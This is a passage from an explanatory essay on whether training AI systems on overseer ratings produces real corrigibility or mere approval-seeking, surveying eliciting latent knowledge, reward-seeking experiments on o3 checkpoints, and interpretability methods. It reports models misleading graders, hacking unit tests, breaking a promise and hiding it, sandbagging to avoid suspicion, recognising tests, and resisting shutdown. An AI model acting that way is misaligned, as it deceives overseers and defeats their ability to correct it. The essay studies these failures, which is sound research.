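The separation also depends on small concealments failing, and they sometimes succeed. In the 1,000 records, a misleading report may differ from an honest one only by omitting a sentence about the second copy. The omission succeeded because the overseer read only the report, and it would probably have failed if the overseer had routinely checked the logs. With a careless overseer, a system could move from candid to concealed behaviour in small steps without ever receiving a low rating.

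Christiano doubts that developers can rely on the separation in training. He considers two ways they might use it, but doesn't think either works robustly. If they could measure the distance between behaviours, the badly rated region would act as a buffer that defines the two groups. Alternatively, gradient descent might find the candid group first and then have trouble crossing the badly rated region to reach the other one. When a reader asked whether the groups would still be separate in a realistic space of plans with many dimensions, he answered that he doesn't think anyone can precisely define distance in a way that separates them. He still thinks the two groups get high ratings for different reasons, and that people trying to train corrigibility need to understand the difference. He also thinks it is usually better to study a closely related problem in which the desired behaviour is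 easier to state.

### A reporter that answers as a person would

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report things that it represents internally but that people can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor takes the start of a camera recording and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the recording. The system carries out plans whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of those plans keep the diamond safe, but others tamper with the camera or let someone replace the diamond with a fake. To predict the recording correctly in those cases, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way.

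The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can supply reliable answers only for scenes that people fully understand, and they hope the reporter will also be honest about harder scenes. Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's state that correspond to the diamond and converts them into human terms. The human simulator uses only the recording, the actions and the predicted pictures to work out what a person would believe after seeing them.

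In a question-answering system, the approval proxy is the human simulator, a reporter that gives the answer a human overseer would believe. It copies any mistakes in the labels, so those mistakes give it a lower loss than a truthful reporter. If the labels have no mistakes, the two reporters have identical loss.

Christiano and his co-authors then consider better sources of labels, and each time they describe a bad reporter that would still fit:

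| Who supplies the labels | Bad reporter that still fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A person who watches the recording | One that infers what this person would | Tampering that the person would miss |
| The person who planned the tampering | One that makes the best possible inference using human concepts | An attack based on physics that people don't understand |
| A person with AI research assistants | One that uses everything the assistants could teach people on a limited computing budget | An attack that depends on anything beyond that |

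The second row corresponds to the engineer in the 1,000 records. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. An operator plans an attack around the ninth, while an observer checks the 12th, 17th and 90th and concludes that nothing is wrong. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that copies the observer gives the wrong answer. A reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses on a person's behalf answers correctly, but would still miss an attack that no person could have thought of.

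People could go further and adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even if they could never have developed it themselves. That model might have no element corresponding to "diamond". If so, people could use it to label only the pictures.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can find one plausible counterexample. They make no claim about how often training would produce a human simulator.

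### When a proof applies

Friedl and colleagues formally define goal-environment ambiguity in a way that covers the CoinRun experiments, and they apply the same approach to honest reporting. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. An agent that instead gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable is an evaluation simulator. This concept generalises the human simulator, because the evaluator could also be a machine.

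One example is an agent that predicts whether a piece of code is correct. A human engineer labels the training data, and every label is right. The agent could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer will decide, and both policies are optimal in training. They differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

They prove two results about such cases. The first applies when the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator, where "robustly capable" means that the agent earns the highest possible reward under any change to its environment. The ten hidden copies are mistakes of this kind because they all have the same cause. If the overseer had instead pressed the wrong button at random ten times, no policy could have predicted those errors, and honest behaviour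 could still have earned the highest expected reward.

The second result covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Both results have important limits:

- **Indifference:** the second result doesn't apply to a method that favours honest agents for some reason other than their score in training.
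- **Optimality:** the first result concerns agents that get every available bit of reward. An actual network may stop short of this. If it learned the intended concept first, it might be as slow to abandon a 99% accurate rule as the classifier with two weights was, despite the ten bad labels.
- **Passive answers:** the first result assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect anything except its reward. This suits a question-answering system better than one that can switch off a log or restart a job.
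- **Shared concepts:** the formal model assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so it leaves out the case in which the agent has no equivalent of "diamond".

The theorems show that correct labels are not enough to guarantee honesty. Developers would need another reason to expect a model to learn the honest rule, and there are several arguments that one exists.

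### Is the overseer harder to model?

A pretrained language model may already have the relevant concepts, in which case the 1,000 labels would only need to select corrigibility from among them. Rohin Shah similarly thinks that a model must learn much of human values to predict text on the internet. However, the same text includes many people telling their managers what they want to hear, so the labels could select the approval proxy instead. The counterexamples in *Eliciting latent knowledge* concern which rule a model uses to answer a question, and already assume that it understands the question and could answer it correctly.

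Another argument is that predicting an overseer should be the harder task. A human simulator needs a model of everything a person believes and how they reason, while a direct translator needs only the correspondence between a few human concepts and the predictor's internal state. If training favours simple rules, or if developers add a regulariser (an extra penalty on some property of the model, such as its complexity), training might produce the translator instead of the simulator.

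The loss of 56 on the 1,000 records is equivalent to about 81 bits, since one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69. If we add the length of a rule to the length of the corrections it needs, the approval proxy would have the shorter total if describing it took less than 81 bits more than describing the intended concept. A complete model of a person's reasoning would take vastly more than that, but a network that already contains such a model needs only to refer to it, and 81 bits is about ten characters of ordinary text. The proxy's advantage grows with the amount of data. With a million records and the same 1% error rate, it would be about 81,000 bits. Gradient descent does not actually minimise description length, so this is only a rough guide to how mistakes in the labels trade off against simplicity.

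Christiano and colleagues consider several regularisers and find a counterexample to each:

- **Complexity:** the size of the human simulator depends only on the human's model of the world, but the direct translator may have to grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, a rule for finding the people in it could become very long.
- **Computing time:** the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to reason through the scene again. But if the reasoning needed in training is easy, the simulator may still be cheaper. They find this idea more promising than the first and can't rule out a training set that would give the translator a lasting advantage.
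- **Using early results:** a reporter that reads the diamond's state shouldn't have to wait for the final predicted pictures, so developers could penalise reporters that depend on them. However, suppose a robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. The reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can tell whether the theft will happen, so it may be quicker to report the belief.

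After publishing the report, the Alignment Research Center held a competition for further ideas. *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the pictures are the same. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations a person would consider possible. Its answers vary, but they don't convey what the predictor represents.

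None of this shows that the overseer is easier to model in practice. The competing rules are also closer in difficulty for a corrigibility classifier than for a reporter connected to a physics model, because both of the classifier's rules use concepts that people write about. Arguments from simplicity therefore leave the question open for language models, and the answer may vary with the model and the kind of overseer.

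### Aiming at approval on purpose

Approval can be the intended target. In 2014, Christiano proposed that developers could build "approval-directed" agents, which choose actions according to what an overseer would approve of. In his example, an agent, Arthur, estimates the rating that a human overseer, Hugh, would give each available action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

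Christiano expects errors to be less dangerous because Arthur doesn't have to pursue an outcome of his own. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will behave half-heartedly, and Hugh will probably notice and correct the problem. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error. Arthur can also help improve his own design, because Hugh can approve of changes to it. However, Arthur can only do as well as both he and Hugh can judge. For example, Arthur would play the chess moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if he could find better ones himself. To address this, Christiano proposes starting with a weak agent and a simple overseer and strengthening both together.

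Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh rates actions. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates actions by how good their consequences are, he might give a short detour 0.999 when the bridge is safe and 1 when it isn't. The detour would then have the higher expected rating, and Arthur would take it.

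Unlike the approval proxy, this design uses the rating Hugh would give on reflection. If he had thought at length and knew about the second copy of the job, he would not approve of the misleading report. If Arthur could estimate that rating correctly, aiming at it would produce much the same behaviour as corrigibility, at least if Hugh wants to remain able to correct him.

The labels, though, record the ratings Hugh gave. They fit both the rating he would give on reflection and the rating he would give on the evidence he saw, except when he was misled, in which case they fit the second better. Christiano says he is less comfortable with a version of Arthur that learns approval entirely from examples, and he would not use it where the stakes are high. He also warns that if Hugh specifies the wrong overseer by mistake, the agent might have a reason to deceive him, and that learning from examples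 seems particularly prone to such problems.

Hugh might also give a high rating to an action he doesn't understand, and a simple search for the highest rating could find it. Christiano suggests making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed as well. Hugh wouldn't approve of looking for such errors, so Arthur wouldn't look for them. One commenter objected that this only moves the errors in Hugh's ratings down a level. Christiano's suggestion requires an agent that already follows Hugh's intentions when choosing what to think about, and we could not tell from labels on its finished actions whether it does.

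### Shah and Yudkowsky

Rohin Shah thinks that corrigibility is probably a relatively clear concept for an intelligent system, and so relatively easy to learn by gradient descent. In November 2021, he discussed this online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. They considered training a system on human judgements in situations where it is too weak to do much harm or fool the people judging it, then relying on what it learned there once it becomes more powerful. For example, Shah suggested training a system to reply to emails and social media posts, with users rating the replies. He was not confident that this plan was safe or that it was unsafe, but he would not be very surprised if the intended behaviour were natural enough for a system to learn from such examples.

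Yudkowsky was confident that it would fail. He expects a system's general ability to plan and achieve things to carry over to new situations, but not its corrigibility. The tasks he thinks matter most, such as designing advanced technology, are very different from any task that people could safely label. The system's thinking would also have changed by then, so whatever training had attached to its earlier thinking might no longer apply. He also thinks corrigibility conflicts with the coherent planning that training rewards, because of the incentive to resist correction that the 2015 paper describes. Nate Soares, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, added that almost every training task rewards effective planning, but far fewer involve the specific values that developers want.

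This prediction doesn't depend on overseers making mistakes. Yudkowsky would expect a system trained on 1,000 perfectly labelled records to stop being corrigible once it was powerful enough, whether or not it had learned the approval proxy. He treats overseers' inability to tell good examples from bad ones as a separate problem.

His main evidence is that he and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute failed to solve the shutdown-button problem from that paper, even with many ideas that the paper left out. Their failure is evidence that corrigibility and coherent planning are hard to combine in a formal agent that maximises a fixed goal, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks, whose behaviour may not follow from any such goal. Shah objected that the formal work seemed to impose corrigibility from outside on an agent that already had a goal, while he meant an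 agent whose goal was itself corrigible.

As an example, Shah cited cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to fulfil a human's goals while uncertain what they are. Such an agent has reason to ask questions, accept some corrections and avoid irreversible actions. Yudkowsky replied that it does these things only because it still has something to learn from people, and will stop deferring once it has learned enough. Shah agreed that the agent would not reliably let people shut it down, but still thought the example showed that competent planning is compatible with helping people and learning what they want.

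In the same discussion, Soares gave three reasons why a weak system might accept correction. It might be corrigible, it might be pursuing good ends and find the correction useful, or it might have some other goal and judge that accepting is better than risking shutdown. All three would produce the same behaviour in the 1,000 records, so the labels would not distinguish them. Unlike a system that learned the approval proxy, a system with either of the last two motives need not care about the rating itself. A system that accepts correction only to avoid shutdown might stop once it expected to resist successfully, even if the overseer was watching and would disapprove.

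## Do language models learn what graders reward?

Developers already train language models on the judgments of people and automated graders, so existing models can provide evidence about whether this training teaches a model to pursue the judgment itself. Most studies concern coding and honesty, and only a few concern corrigibility.

### Wrong answers that people accept

Many chatbots learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly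 answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. After RLHF, people judged more answers correct, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

In the notation of the 1,000 records, training raised the verdict *h*(*e*(*x*)) without improving what the verdict was supposed to measure. The result doesn't show how the model did this, and it may have learned a persuasive style because persuasive answers scored well, which would be the surface form of the approval proxy. To find out whether a model acts on its expectations about an overseer, researchers need to change those expectations and see whether its behaviour changes.

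### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, run at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The paper defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it has a concept of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. The boat-racing agent that circled the lagoon would not count, because it had no concept of a grader. The definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal.

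This tendency sometimes appears in the reasoning that models write before acting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. On tests designed to elicit such behaviour, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model wrote about satisfying a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy one in 39–42%.

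Written reasoning is an incomplete guide, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. It can also write at length about several possible graders, which makes it hard to tell which thought led to the action. Højmark and colleagues therefore ask whether the model would have behaved differently if it had believed something else about the grader. To change its beliefs, they use synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model on machine-written documents that treat some claim as true. Their procedure has five steps:

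1. Choose two coding styles that are equally correct. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a one-line "list comprehension" or with a longer "for-loop".
2. Write a description of a fictional world in which the grader rewards one style and another party prefers the other. The other party is the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that should matter little, European Union law.
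3. Have a language model turn each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. The documents cover only what each party wants and never describe AI models acting on it, since the model might simply imitate them.
4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants comprehensions and the other party wants loops, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
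5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and compare how often they use comprehensions.

The measure is the first copy's rate of comprehensions minus the second copy's. If the first copy uses them in 90% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points toward the grader's preference. A model that followed the users instead would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero.

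The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, which are ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) for a rate *r*, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is as large as one from 90% to 93.1%.

The researchers included a second party after a simpler design failed. In early experiments, each set of documents described only one party's preference. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and started using comprehensions. Its behaviour changed about as much whichever party the documents described, so the change didn't reveal whom it was trying to please. The same problem would affect a well-intentioned model, which might reasonably infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. It can't reasonably infer this when the documents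 state that the users want the opposite.

### Testing the measurement on models with known preferences

Nobody knows in advance which party an ordinary model favours, so the researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to favour a particular one. They put OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in simulated workspaces where the documents recorded conflicting wishes from users, a grader and OpenAI's leadership. They told it to side with one of the three, kept the runs in which it did, and rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own aim. They then fine-tuned the model on these runs, and repeated the process for the other two parties.

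On short Python problems, the measurement identified the right party for all three models. For example, when the documents put the grader and the users in conflict, the grader-pleasing model had an 81-point gap in the grader's favour. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader on average.

Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the measurement. They found that gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader before this training, and that the training moved it towards users on all four sets of tasks. The evidence for the original lean comes from the method they were testing, so it can't fully validate that method. But the models' answers to direct questions provide some independent support. When the researchers asked the three models whom they aimed to please, the user-pleasing model named users on 82% of questions, while the other two named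 their own party on 99% and 94%, which suggests that the training towards users worked less well.

A second check used two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that another group, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The tasks were scored by unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right output. Both models learned to cheat by editing the test files. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, doesn't require reward-seeking, because a model could learn one trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without learning to pursue whatever the grader rewards.

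The cheating models also followed the grader's supposed preferences in coding style, which have nothing to do with editing tests. This is what we would expect if they had become more responsive to the grader. The table gives the average gap in the grader's favour across the three opposing parties on short Python problems, in percentage points.

| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
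| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply than Kimi K2.5, which matches the larger change. Kimi K2.5's results were less consistent elsewhere. On a task about keeping promises, its gaps were small or negative and very uncertain, partly because it hardly ever used one of the coding styles.

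### Four checkpoints of o3

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, of o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three pairs of coding styles, six pairings of the four parties and both directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks. Ten of these put the model in an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a safety report, but this part of the study counted only the style of the code.

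Averaged over the 14 sets, the grader's advantage over each other party grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on the short Python problems and the promise task but uneven elsewhere. On one set built around moral dilemmas, the researchers estimate only a 17% probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown.

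The small gaps between the other parties are weaker evidence than they might seem, because each gap measures only the difference in influence between two parties. If a later checkpoint responded more to everything in the documents, the gap between two equally influential parties would stay at zero, while any existing preference for the grader would look larger. Højmark and colleagues therefore looked for signs that later checkpoints made more use of the documents and found some. On the ten ethical-conflict sets, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, about 1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers and 11% of the latest checkpoint's mentioned the preferences described in the documents.

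To allow for this, they recalculated the gaps using only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The gap in the grader's favour still almost certainly grew on average. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on each of the ten ethical-conflict sets, and none on several, so the comparison relies on little data.

The checkpoints also mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's, although they could usually give the other parties' preferences when asked directly. They may have cared more about the grader, or programming tasks may have reminded them of graders. The researchers suggest testing this with tasks where the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, but they have not yet done so. The style guide is at least as closely associated with programming as a grader is, so if a model still followed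 the grader, its behavior would be harder to explain by association alone.

### Breaking a promise to a supervisor

Coding style is convenient to measure because little depends on it, but a preference for single quotation marks is not an alignment problem. In another experiment, the fictional documents described situations in which a rule prevents an AI agent from completing its task, and stated whether the grader rewards agents that secretly break the rule or agents that admit failure. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy learned the reverse.

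The test was a programming task that the model could finish only with a particular file-editing tool. To get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The model could then keep its promise and leave the task unfinished, or break it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
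|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early checkpoint.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so they didn't make an honest model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards completion barely changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more careful, regardless of what the grader rewarded. Comparing the two columns accounts for such an effect if it is equally strong in both copies.

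The copy in the last column kept its promise nine times out of ten, so testing that copy alone would make the model look honest. The same checkpoint usually lied when it held the opposite belief about the grader, which is the pattern that the approval proxy would produce. In both columns, the late checkpoint also went against what it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted, so it wasn't simply obeying its developer.

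The researchers picked one transcript to illustrate how the model could reach this decision. The model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, even if the agent completes the task. It then considered whether a grader would accept an honest admission that it couldn't finish, and decided that the grader probably ran unit tests, which would fail. It made the promise, called the tool anyway and didn't tell the user, and in its reasoning it described this as deception.

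The results were similar on a second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it reports false figures to a regulator. The model's belief about the grader had little effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one. But both tests resemble the situations in the documents, where a rule interferes with an agent's task, so the model didn't have to apply its new belief to anything very unfamiliar.

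### How far these results can be trusted

The checkpoints come from partway through a run without safety training, so the 87% figure doesn't describe the behaviour of the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Safety training might have reduced the tendency, or it might have taught the model that graders reward honesty, which would produce the same good behaviour for a different reason. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it didn't include a safety-trained version of o3.

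The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The experiment also measures only the relative weight a model gives to four parties. The model might give more weight to something the researchers didn't include, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave.

Fine-tuning on 9,200 documents also produces a new model, and the researchers want to draw conclusions about the original. They assume that the documents change only the intended beliefs, but they did not compare the two models across a broad range of unrelated tasks. The method took extensive adjustment before it worked reliably, so if it found no reward-seeking in another model, this might mean only that the documents had not worked. Future models might also recognise that someone has planted a belief, though there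 was little sign of this so far. An automated search of about 80,000 answers, followed by a manual check of the suspicious ones, found one in which the model wondered whether what it had learned about the grader was a red herring.

The most serious challenge comes from another experiment by the same team, which used a simpler version of the method that stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt. This version also worked on models with a known preference, and it also showed that both the early and late checkpoints of o3 favoured the grader. But it did not show that the tendency had grown. With the statement in two of the three possible positions in the prompt, the early checkpoint followed the grader more than the late one did.

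Højmark and colleagues trust the documents more. They think the late checkpoint was more likely to treat a stated conflict as a test and to reason about what the tester wanted, which made the result harder to interpret. It was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers also favour the documents because the documents produce the order they expected. They expect reward-seeking to grow during reinforcement learning because working out what the grader wants works in almost every task. Someone who doubts that expectation is left with two methods that agree that the o3 checkpoints favoured the grader but disagree about whether further training made them favour it more.

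### Safety training that worked only in chat

One might expect safety training to fix a model like the late o3 checkpoint. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tried it on a misbehaving model. They first gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming environments that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses to train its own systems. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage while working as a programming agent.

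The researchers then applied RLHF safety training with ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-like tests but continued to misbehave on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to complete a job in several steps.

The chat labels fitted the rules "behave well" and "behave well in conversations" equally, and the model's behaviour afterwards matched the second. The model need not have reasoned about graders to learn this. Conversation format is easy to detect, much like the camera angles in the robot experiments, and a model could learn to associate it with a certain way of behaving. More varied safety training reduced the problem, as did inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the cheating is acceptable.

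If a model does reason about graders, safety training could fail in another way. Højmark and colleagues suggest that it might only teach such a model what graders reward in the situations covered by training, and leave its underlying preferences unchanged. As preliminary support, they cite an earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

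Either mechanism could affect corrigibility training. If all 1,000 labelled records came from conversations in which a person asks a system to stop, a system trained on them might accept correction reliably in conversation but keep a job running when it is working by itself and a monitoring program sends the request to stop.

### Experiments on corrigibility

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to build corrigibility into the reward without relying on labelled examples of corrigible behaviour. The method converts almost any goal into one that gives the agent no reason to resist changes.

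In one of Hudson's examples, an agent moves across a grid towards a target. On the way, it must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere in the grid disables such requests. An agent rewarded only for reaching the target will go straight there and refuse to shut down. If its designers forbid refusal, it will detour to press the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it will cross the tile repeatedly to trigger requests. Soares and colleagues had the same difficulty setting the payoff for shutdown in their toy model.

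Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse any request without penalty, so the agent has no reason to spend effort preventing requests. The method then values each action as if the agent had refused, whether or not it does, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The numbers in the table are made up to illustrate the effect, with a bonus of 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
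|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 5 | 9.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

The best action is now to go straight to the target and accept any shutdown request, as the designers wanted. The agent also receives its reward as soon as it chooses an action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its ability to pursue the goal in future.

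Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal accepts changes sent through designated channels and performs no worse, provided that the original goal places no value on its own survival. An action must also have the same consequences whichever goal the agent has. Interfering with the channels must make the agent at least slightly worse off, since it would otherwise have no reason to leave them alone.

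These proofs describe an agent that acts optimally for the new goal, but training may not produce one. The CoinRun agents had a correct reward and still learned to run to the end of the level. An agent trained on Hudson's reward could likewise learn a different goal that agrees with the reward in training. The reward also depends on a prediction of how well each action would turn out, and the CoinRun critic shows that such predictions can rely on a proxy too.

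Hudson reports that in simple grid environments, agents trained with standard methods resisted correction, while the transformation was effective. In an experiment with language models, a change to the prompt drastically reduced how often the models disguised their written reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. This shows that a model can behave more corrigibly when its instructions describe the right goal. Because the experiment changed the prompt and not the training, it doesn't show what a model would learn from corrigibility labels.

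Potham and Harms's *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* proposes a way to train models but doesn't report results from a model trained that way.

One of the o3 study's 14 sets of tasks could have measured corrigibility, because it adapts a test of resistance to shutdown. The model works through a series of small jobs and then learns that the next step will shut down its machine. It is told to allow this, but it could edit the shutdown script to keep running. The researchers recorded only the style of the code it wrote along the way. Recording whether the model left the script alone under each belief about the grader would extend the promise experiment to shutdown.

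Even that would test models with no corrigibility training. None of these studies trained a language model on corrigibility labels and then tested it in new situations where the overseer would approve of the wrong behaviour.

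## Telling two identically behaving models apart

Suppose developers train two models on the 1,000 corrigibility records. One becomes corrigible, and the other learns the approval proxy. Both do equally well on new records from the same source. To tell them apart, the developers can look for an input on which the two rules lead to different behaviour, or examine the computation inside each model.

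### When the model recognises the test

Conflict inputs, such as a CoinRun level with the coin moved, worked well on image classifiers and game agents, which had no concept of a test. To test for the approval proxy, developers need a situation in which the overseer would accept the wrong behaviour because the overseer can't see something that the developers can. For example, they could let a system run a second copy of a job on another machine, lead it to believe that nobody reads that machine's logs, and then read them. A corrigible system would stop the copy or mention it. But whoever reads the logs is also an overseer, so a system that learned the approval proxy would also stop the copy, and pass the test, if it suspected that someone was reading them.

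Højmark and colleagues document three cases in which a model treated a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Another thought the grader's preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. The third, GPT-5.5, wrote code in the style the users wanted. The first case is the most awkward for a tester because the model sided with users to please a grader. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how common the problem is.

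Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task. The model deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be corrigible or to have learned the approval proxy. A corrigible model always passes, but a model with the proxy passes only when it recognises the test, which happens 90% of the time. One pass lowers the probability that the model learned the proxy only from 50% to 47%. Ten passes would lower it to 26% if the model's chances of recognising each test were independent. But if the ten tests share a feature that reveals them as tests, the model may recognise all of them, and the last nine passes add almost no evidence.

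Planting beliefs through fine-tuning documents, as in the o3 experiments, keeps the conflict out of the prompt, where a model could easily detect it. Other researchers examine the model's internals instead.

### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) deliberately created fully ambiguous data. They trained a classifier on short professional biographies from only two groups, male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession predicted every label equally well. The classifier used the internal representations of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

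Such a model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

**x** = *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + … + **b** + **ε**

Here **x** is the original list, each **v** is a fixed direction called a feature, and each *f* measures how active that feature is. Most of the *f* values are zero for any given text. **b** is the same for every text, and **ε** is the part of **x** that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce. People can often work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

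The researchers' method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
2. Have a person inspect each of these and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
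3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same ambiguous biographies, to recover any skill lost in step 3.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives percentages. "Matches gender" is how often the classifier's answer agreed with the person's gender, which would be 50% for a classifier that ignored gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

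| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ambiguous data | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced, correctly labelled data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Female professors and male nurses are the conflict examples. Judging from the first two columns, the original classifier followed gender on about 75% of them, and the retrained one on about 9%. The researchers achieved this reduction without any labelled conflict examples. Retraining on ambiguous data did not restore the gender rule, because the features it relied on were gone.

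Removing the features that people picked by inspection worked about as well as using the balanced data's labels to find and remove the 55 features that most affected gender accuracy. The classifier got 88.5% of professions right in both cases, but accuracy on its worst group was lower with the second method, at 62.9%.

SHIFT depends on the proxy having features separate from those of the intended concept. When the researchers tried individual neurons instead of autoencoder features, they could interpret almost none of them and abandoned that version. The method also depends on the autoencoder finding the relevant features. The one they used left 1–15% of the variation in the model's internal states unexplained, and a proxy in that remainder would stay in the classifier. Finally, a person has to recognise each feature and know whether it should matter. That was easy here because gender is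 familiar and has no bearing on whether someone is a nurse.

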